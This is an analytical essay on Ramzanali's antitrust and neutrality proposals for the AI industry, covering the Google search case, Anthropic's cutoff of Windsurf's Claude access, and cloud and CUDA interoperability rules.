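Ramzanali presents both rules as extensions of what American law has done before. The effect of such rules depends heavily on how they define ownership. The Hepburn Act banned railroads from carrying their own coal, but in *United States v. Delaware & Hudson Co.* (1909), the Supreme Court decided that holding shares in a coal company did not give a railroad an "interest" in the coal, so railroads could keep their mines in subsidiaries. Ramzanali's cloud draft guards against this by defining control and beneficial interest in detail. The hardware rule does not yet have such definitions.

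The Glass-Steagall provisions of 1933 are a better precedent for a forced break-up, because they made J. P. Morgan & Co. split into a commercial bank and the investment bank Morgan Stanley. Regulators and courts weakened the division over the following decades, and Congress repealed the law's limits on common ownership in 1999. Lehman Brothers, whose collapse made the 2008 crisis much worse, was an investment bank that no commercial bank owned, which is evidence against the view that the crisis would have been milder if the law had stayed strong. Ramzanali told The Capitol Forum that technology companies don't closely resemble the banks of 2008, because they can't suffer a bank run.

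IBM's history gives weaker support for a breakup, because the company kept both its hardware and software businesses. In 1969, under pressure from antitrust suits, it began to sell software separately from its machines, and Ramzanali credits this with the birth of the modern software industry. The episode shows that separate pricing can help new companies without any change of ownership. The Justice Department sought to break IBM up but dropped the case after 13 years, which supports his preference for a statute over a lawsuit.

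### The Google search case

He has nevertheless joined one lawsuit, the search monopoly case against Google, as an outside adviser to the court. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Mehta later declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser or Android phone software, and let it keep paying Apple roughly $20 billion a year to be the default search engine in Safari, as long as the deal was not exclusive. According to Bloomberg Law's *Don't Expect AI To Disrupt Google's Monopoly on Search* (2025), Mehta thought Google needed to change little, partly because AI would bring it new competition.

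Ramzanali and the lawyer Joel Thayer filed a brief against this decision in the appeals court. In a 2026 ProMarket article, "Google's Search Monopoly Money Will Let It Purchase the AI Market", they argue that Google used its search profits to build its position in AI, for example by buying the research company DeepMind for $650 million in 2014. Google can also show AI to people who didn't seek it out. By May 2026, more than 43 percent of Google searches returned an AI-written summary. In January 2026, Google and Apple announced that Google's Gemini would power Apple's assistant, Siri. If Anthropic beats Gemini, Google still gains as Anthropic's investor and supplier.

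Their legal argument is simpler. A company that breaks the law to keep one monopoly should not escape a remedy because it faces competition in a newer market. They borrow an example from the FTC, which said that the only supermarket in town is still the only supermarket after it starts selling pet food. This is persuasive if chatbots and search are separate markets, but Mehta's reasoning is stronger if people ask chatbots questions they would once have typed into Google, because chatbots then compete directly with search. ProMarket's *Will GenAI Break Google's Dominance in Search* (2025) responds that an AI company must still overcome the obstacles that defeated earlier search engines, including Google's scale, data and default placement.

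The claim that monopoly profits paid for Google's place in AI is harder to prove. Google says people use its search engine because it is better, and The Edge Singapore reports that Mehta agreed it was the best and that Google had kept spending to improve it. Google would therefore have earned some of those profits without the illegal deals. In 2017, Google's researchers also published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, so its search profits helped create its main rival in chatbots. OpenAI and Google each announced a billion monthly users in the same week of August 2026.

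The lawsuit would also divide Google in a different place from either of his rules. The article's main complaint is that Google can promote Gemini through Search, Chrome and Android. His cloud and hardware rules would leave all of these in one company because they are software. A court order to sell Chrome would address the complaint directly, but Google would keep its cloud business and chips. In the second half of 2026, Ramzanali and Thayer expected the D.C. Circuit to consider the appeal in the coming months.

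### What would a break-up cost?

Google designs its chips, runs the data centres and trains the models that use them, so its engineers can adjust each to suit the others. Ramzanali and Thayer count this among Google's advantages, writing that OpenAI and Anthropic have fewer ways to "achieve efficiencies". If integration makes Google more efficient, breaking it up would remove some of that efficiency.

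The hardware rule would limit the loss by letting a cloud company keep its chip designers. Only the link between chips and models would break, and contracts could replace part of it. Microsoft designed its Maia 100 chip in partnership with OpenAI, and Anthropic uses chips that Amazon designed. But both suppliers had invested billions in the developer they worked with, so these examples don't show that companies without ownership ties would cooperate as closely or reveal as much about their plans.

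A break-up would also reduce the money available for AI, since Alphabet could no longer fund data centres from its search profits. Ramzanali partly accepts this and regards less subsidy as an advantage. Developers can also raise money elsewhere. The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble* says OpenAI and Anthropic both filed in June 2026 to go public, with an expected valuation of up to $1 trillion. Going public makes them less dependent on their suppliers, but it also means more ordinary savers would lose money if the shares fell.

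Breaking up a company could raise prices for customers. Suppose an AI service would have no buyers at $100 and gains one buyer for every dollar the price falls. A single company with no running costs earns most by charging $50, and 50 people buy. If that company is divided into a cloud monopoly and a software monopoly, the cloud company charges $50 for computing, the software company adds $25, and only 25 people buy at $75. Combined profit falls from $2,500 to $1,875, so customers and owners both lose. Economists call this double marginalisation. The effect would be milder in practice, because cloud companies compete and can agree contracts that avoid the second mark-up. The risk is greater for chips, where Nvidia has few rivals.

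Ramzanali argues that the separated companies may be worth more, in reply to the charge that a break-up would punish shareholders. Amazon's owners would exchange one asset for another, and an independent AWS could win customers, such as retailers, that don't want to buy computing from a competitor. Investors could buy into the cloud business alone, and its managers could make plans that don't suit Amazon's retail business. He cites several investors and former executives who have recommended such a split, and a 2018 estimate that AWS alone could be worth $600 billion.

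If they are right, it is odd that the companies have not already split up. Managers may prefer to run something larger, or they may know of benefits from integration that outsiders can't see. A higher share price also would not show that customers were better off, because investors would pay more for a company that could raise its prices. The reply is strongest for AWS, which already has outside customers and large profits, and weak for Meta, whose data centres have never had to compete for customers.

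## What access and switching rules would he impose?

In *AI Neutrality*, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) propose an equal-treatment rule to protect companies that build on a competitor's model, such as the maker of the patent-drafting tool. A provider that opens an API to outsiders could not unjustly or unreasonably discriminate among similarly situated customers in access, latency (the delay before a reply), cost or quality of service.

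The rule takes its wording from the Communications Act of 1934, which governed telephone companies, and its idea from net neutrality, the principle that a broadband company should carry all lawful traffic on equal terms. The law professor Tim Wu coined the term "net neutrality" in 2003. OpenAI's start-up fund, for example, has invested in Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers and uses OpenAI's models, so OpenAI gains if Harvey beats other legal start-ups that use the same models. Under the rule, OpenAI could still charge more for faster service, but it would have to offer Harvey's competitors the same deal.

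The model bill would also ban a provider from bundling a model with an unrelated product, favouring its affiliates when computing is scarce, or charging customers for switching models or using several at once. The provider could not use private information from a customer's application to compete with that application. It would have to publish its prices and discounts, its reasons for refusing service, and its policy on who gets priority. The exceptions cover foreign adversaries and companies under sanctions, compliance with other laws, and protection against fraud and security threats.

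The bill leaves open who would enforce it. Congress could choose the FTC, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) or a new regulator, and could also let states and injured companies sue. The bill's definition of a foundation model also needs to be narrower, because it covers any machine-learning component that produces outputs from inputs, which would include a spam filter.

### How Windsurf lost its access to Claude

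Ramzanali and Rajan's main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool let programmers choose among models from several developers. In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was in talks to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, and in early May it reported that the two companies had reached a deal.

Later that month Anthropic released its Claude 4 models. The American Bazaar reported that three competing coding tools, Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot, seemed to have direct access on launch day, but Windsurf did not. In early June, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic also withdrew nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to the older Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Windsurf said it had been willing to pay for the capacity. It still had a limited supply through other companies,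 and users could connect their own Anthropic accounts, but some left for competitors.

Anthropic first said it was saving capacity for "sustainable partnerships". On June 5 its co-founder Jared Kaplan told a conference that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and also cited a shortage of computing. But nobody had confirmed OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf. Van Klinken (2025) pointed out in *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* that, as far as the public knew, Windsurf was still independent.

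The OpenAI deal then collapsed, partly because Windsurf worried about how OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would affect its product. On July 11 Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other senior staff in a $2.4 billion deal. Three days later Cognition, which makes Devin, bought the rest of the company and said Windsurf would have full access to the latest Claude models, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Paying users had Claude Sonnet 4 again by July 23, TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI's model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025) reported. The timing suggests that OpenAI's involvement mattered more than the shortage, although Anthropic was also adding capacity from Amazon that summer.

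### Would the rule have protected it?

Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have barred Anthropic from cutting Windsurf's access. They are probably right, but a regulator would have to settle several questions before reaching that result.

Anthropic is clearly a covered provider because it sells access to Claude through an API. It also treated Windsurf differently in ways the bill lists, including access and the availability of new versions.

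The regulator would then have to decide whether Windsurf was similarly situated to the coding tools that kept Claude. Windsurf wanted the same service for the same purpose and was willing to pay. Anthropic could cite Windsurf's expected sale to OpenAI as a difference. But OpenAI's fund had led an early investment in Cursor's maker, and GitHub Copilot belonged to Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. Cursor and Copilot both appear to have received Claude 4 at launch, so a link to OpenAI did not normally prevent a customer from getting access. A full takeover would be a closer link, and the bill doesn't specify whether ownership by a rival counts as a relevant difference. If it did, a model developer could cut off any start-up that a competitor tried to buy, and so influence who bought its customers.

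The rule exists to stop Anthropic from cutting off a company like Windsurf because it doesn't want to help a competitor. Anthropic would do better to argue that an OpenAI subsidiary could collect Claude's output and use it to train OpenAI's models. A regulator could address that risk with a contract that banned such use and allowed audits, which would have let Windsurf keep its access.

Even if Windsurf had won a lawsuit, the ruling might have come too late. It got Claude back after about six weeks, and most lawsuits take much longer, so the rule would need temporary orders that restore service while a case is pending. Ramzanali's cloud bill provides for these orders and for triple damages for injured companies. The model bill includes neither yet.

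### What if the shortage were real, or the customer had misused Claude?

Capacity shortages do happen. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold growth but saw more like eightyfold, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?* Suppose Anthropic can handle 80 million requests an hour, but its own tool, Claude Code, needs 40 million and outside coding tools need 60 million. Cutting everyone by the same proportion would give each tool 80 percent of what it needs. If Claude Code kept its full 40 million, the outside tools would get only two-thirds of what they need.

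Anthropic could also prioritize customers with long contracts, as long as every similar customer could sign one. Cutting off Windsurf alone would fail this test unless Windsurf had refused terms that its competitors accepted.

The bill may not cover Claude Code, though. Ramzanali and Rajan say their principle covers a provider's own uses, but the text protects customers against favouritism towards other customers and affiliated "persons", a legal term that includes companies. Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so it is arguably neither a customer nor an affiliated person. Congress would need to say that a provider's own applications count as customers.

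Suppose Anthropic cuts off a coding tool because criminals use it to write malware. Another tool with few such users, or with good safeguards, isn't similarly situated. But if a tool that Anthropic partly owned had the same problem and received only a warning, the difference would be hard to defend. Regulators would have to compare what the customers had done and how they had responded to the misuse, without considering ownership.

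Ramzanali and Rajan clearly intend to let providers act against misuse. But their text mistakenly says that the law does not require providers to protect against fraud or illegal activity, when it should say that the law allows them to. A provider that acted against misuse could still argue that its decision was reasonable.

Government limits on powerful models raise a similar problem. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new Claude models and asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The bill's exception for legal compliance would cover the order to Anthropic but may not cover the request to OpenAI. Without the exception, OpenAI would have to show that vetted and unvetted customers differed in a relevant way, and that it had vetted companies it invested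 in as strictly as the others.

### Would developers still invest?

A developer that builds the best coding model benefits partly because its own coding tool can use the model first. A duty to share the model on equal terms reduces that benefit. The rule sets no maximum price, so the developer could still profit from outside customers, but it might keep its best model out of the API. The bill allows this because the duty applies to models that a company offers to others, and the bill doesn't require a company to start offering one. A developer that earns most of its money from its API would lose a lot by closing it, but one with a popular chatbot or search engine would lose less. If such a company did close its API, start-ups would be worse off than before.

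Others argue that no rule is needed because the leading developer keeps changing. OpenAI received half of business spending on model APIs at the end of 2023 and has since fallen behind Anthropic. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that a market can have a "serial monopoly", in which each leader does lasting damage to application companies in the months its model is ahead. Windsurf's experience gives this some support, since it lost users within weeks even though it offered other developers' models.

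### Discounts, credits and copying in the cloud

In "How to Regulate the Cloud", Ramzanali proposes a similar rule for companies that sell IaaS or PaaS, which would apply even when one of the customers is a subsidiary or an investment. The text leaves out the words "unjust or unreasonable", so it is stricter than the later rule for models. It also bans:

- committed-spend discounts and every other volume discount;
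- cloud credits, free trials and similar offers to new customers;
- bundles that combine cloud services with unrelated products;
- priority for affiliated companies when chips or other resources are scarce;
- egress fees and any other charge for moving data out;
- obstacles to portability or interoperability;
- the use of private information about a customer's cloud use for anything except providing or improving cloud services.

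Cloud companies would also have to publish all their prices, their policies on refusing service, and how they decide who gets scarce resources. Customers could then compare offers, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google could also see each other's prices. A company has less reason to cut its prices if it knows its rivals will match every cut.

The ban on credits would hurt some of the companies Ramzanali wants to help. A start-up that would have received $100,000 in credits would have to find that money before it had any customers. The ban has no exception for students or government-supported researchers, who also receive credits. Volume discounts have an ordinary business purpose, because a cloud company can plan its data centres better when customers commit in advance. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) completed a cloud market investigation in July 2025 and did not find that committed-spend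 discounts were harming competition.

A milder rule could allow credits and discounts if the terms are published, open to every similar customer, and don't require exclusivity. "AI Neutrality", published four months after the cloud paper, proposes roughly this for model providers, which could offer discounts and trials as long as they publish them and don't discriminate unreasonably.

The rule against copying would stop Amazon from using a retailer's cloud records to plan its own shop, but it has a gap for cloud products. If Amazon saw that a start-up's database service was growing quickly on AWS, it could build its own version. Because a database service is itself a cloud product, Amazon could say it used the information to provide cloud services, which the draft allows. Structural separation would not solve this either, because AWS would keep its databases. Congress could close the gap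 by banning the use of a customer's private data to develop any competing product.

### Moving data and connecting clouds

Portability mainly helps customers leaving a cloud provider, who may need to transfer petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of data and rewrite software over weeks or months. Interoperability mainly helps customers who use several clouds at once and regularly send smaller amounts of data between them.

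Ramzanali gives the example of a life-science company that keeps its records on AWS. It analyses its business on Azure because it likes the tools, trains genomic models on CoreWeave because chips are cheaper, and runs the finished models on Google's cloud. A right to portability would help it move its records to another provider once, but to work this way every day, it needs the four systems to exchange data and instructions without new software for each transfer. Genomic datasets can be very large, so the company might copy most of its data to CoreWeave once and send only updates afterwards.

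For portability, his bill would require a cloud company to hand over the data a customer had supplied or generated, without charge or undue delay. For interoperability, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would publish a yearly list of product types that must work together. NIST would choose the types that customers use most and that can technically be connected, and would require open-source standards where possible. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines, is an existing example of such a standard.

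Common standards can slow new features. A company that improves its database may have to wait for the standard to include the change, or offer it in a form that other clouds can't use. The bill reduces this risk by starting with the most popular products, so a new product would normally be exempt. It would lose the exemption once it became popular, and the company might then invest less in making it different from its competitors.

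The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, already sets switching rules. Cloud providers can require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave, and they normally have 30 days to complete the move. Since January 2024 they have been able to charge departing customers only what the move costs the provider, and from January 12, 2027 they can't charge at all. A customer that uses two clouds at once may still have to pay the cost of transfers between them.

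Ramzanali's ban on egress fees goes much further. It covers any charge for sending data out of a cloud, including the films a streaming company sends to its viewers. Carrying that traffic costs money, so cloud companies would probably raise other prices, and customers who send little data would subsidise those who send a lot. The European approach removes the penalty for leaving with less of this side effect.

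Google, Amazon and Microsoft all dropped fees for departing customers in early 2024, soon after the Data Act became law. This doesn't show that more customers are switching, and the full European ban has yet to start. In the British investigation, the CMA found that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched provider each year, and blamed technical barriers as well as egress fees. It also objected to the way Microsoft licensed its software for use on rival clouds. The inquiry recommended further investigations of Amazon and Microsoft under a newer law that allows the CMA to set rules for individual companies, but it did not impose any rules itself.

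### Opening Nvidia's software

CUDA is the software platform that programmers use to run calculations on Nvidia's chips. In "After the AI Crash", Ramzanali proposes that Congress require chip companies to be neutral and platforms such as CUDA to be interoperable. He gives this proposal one line, citing the AI Now Institute, a research group, but the reasoning is similar to his argument about the cloud. A company with years of code written for CUDA may have to rewrite and retest much of it before using another maker's chips, so switching could cost more even if those chips are cheaper.

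Interoperability could mean requiring Nvidia to document CUDA fully and let competitors build software that runs CUDA programs on their own chips. It could also mean a stronger rule that makes Nvidia publish CUDA's source code, or even adapt it to other companies' hardware. The first rule would lower switching costs without making Nvidia do its competitors' engineering. The stronger versions would take more of Nvidia's return on an investment it began nearly two decades ago, and could discourage other companies from making similar investments.

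The need for a rule also varies by customer. Large developers such as Google and Anthropic already use other chips, so they can work without CUDA. A smaller company with a few engineers would gain more from one.

### Why he wants a statute and a new regulator

Ramzanali and Rajan consider four ways to establish neutrality for models: an act of Congress, an FTC regulation, a court order in an antitrust case, or a voluntary promise by the industry. They prefer a statute. Antitrust cases are slow and would bind one developer at a time, and companies have little reason to keep a promise that costs them money. An FTC rule would be challenged in court. They say it would be the first of its kind in the modern era, overlooking the agency's 2024 ban on contracts that stop workers from joining competitors. But that ban supports their concern, because a federal court in Texas struck it down before it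 took effect, ruling that the FTC had no power to make such rules.

Net neutrality shows the risk of an agency relying on an old law. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC lacked authority to stop the cable company Comcast from slowing file-sharing traffic. The FCC wrote new rules, but in 2014 the court struck down the most important ones because the agency had not classified broadband as a telecommunications service. The FCC adopted that classification in 2015, repealed it in 2017 under a new administration, and restored it in 2024. On January 2, 2025, the Sixth Circuit ruled that the Communications Act of 1934, as amended in 1996, did not allow the classification. The judges interpreted the law themselves because the Supreme Court had recently told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

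A statute that named foundation models and defined discrimination would avoid most of this, but it would be hard to pass. Congress never passed a net neutrality law. States may be able to act sooner. California passed a net neutrality law in 2018, and a federal appeals court let it stand in 2022. Ramzanali and Rajan mention state legislation only in a footnote, but it has a better record so far than the federal route.

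Ramzanali wants a digital regulator to handle competition, privacy and transparency, and he cites proposals for one from both parties. Such a regulator might help apply his own bills. The cloud bill would have NIST choose which products must connect, while the FTC, the Justice Department and the states would all enforce the rules. Deciding whether two customers are similarly situated, or whether a shortage is real, takes engineers who can inspect a provider's records within days. Congress could give the FTC that staff and authority more quickly than it could create a new agency. A new agency makes more sense if Congress adopts rules for several layers of the stack at once, because those rules would involve the same companies and much of the same evidence.
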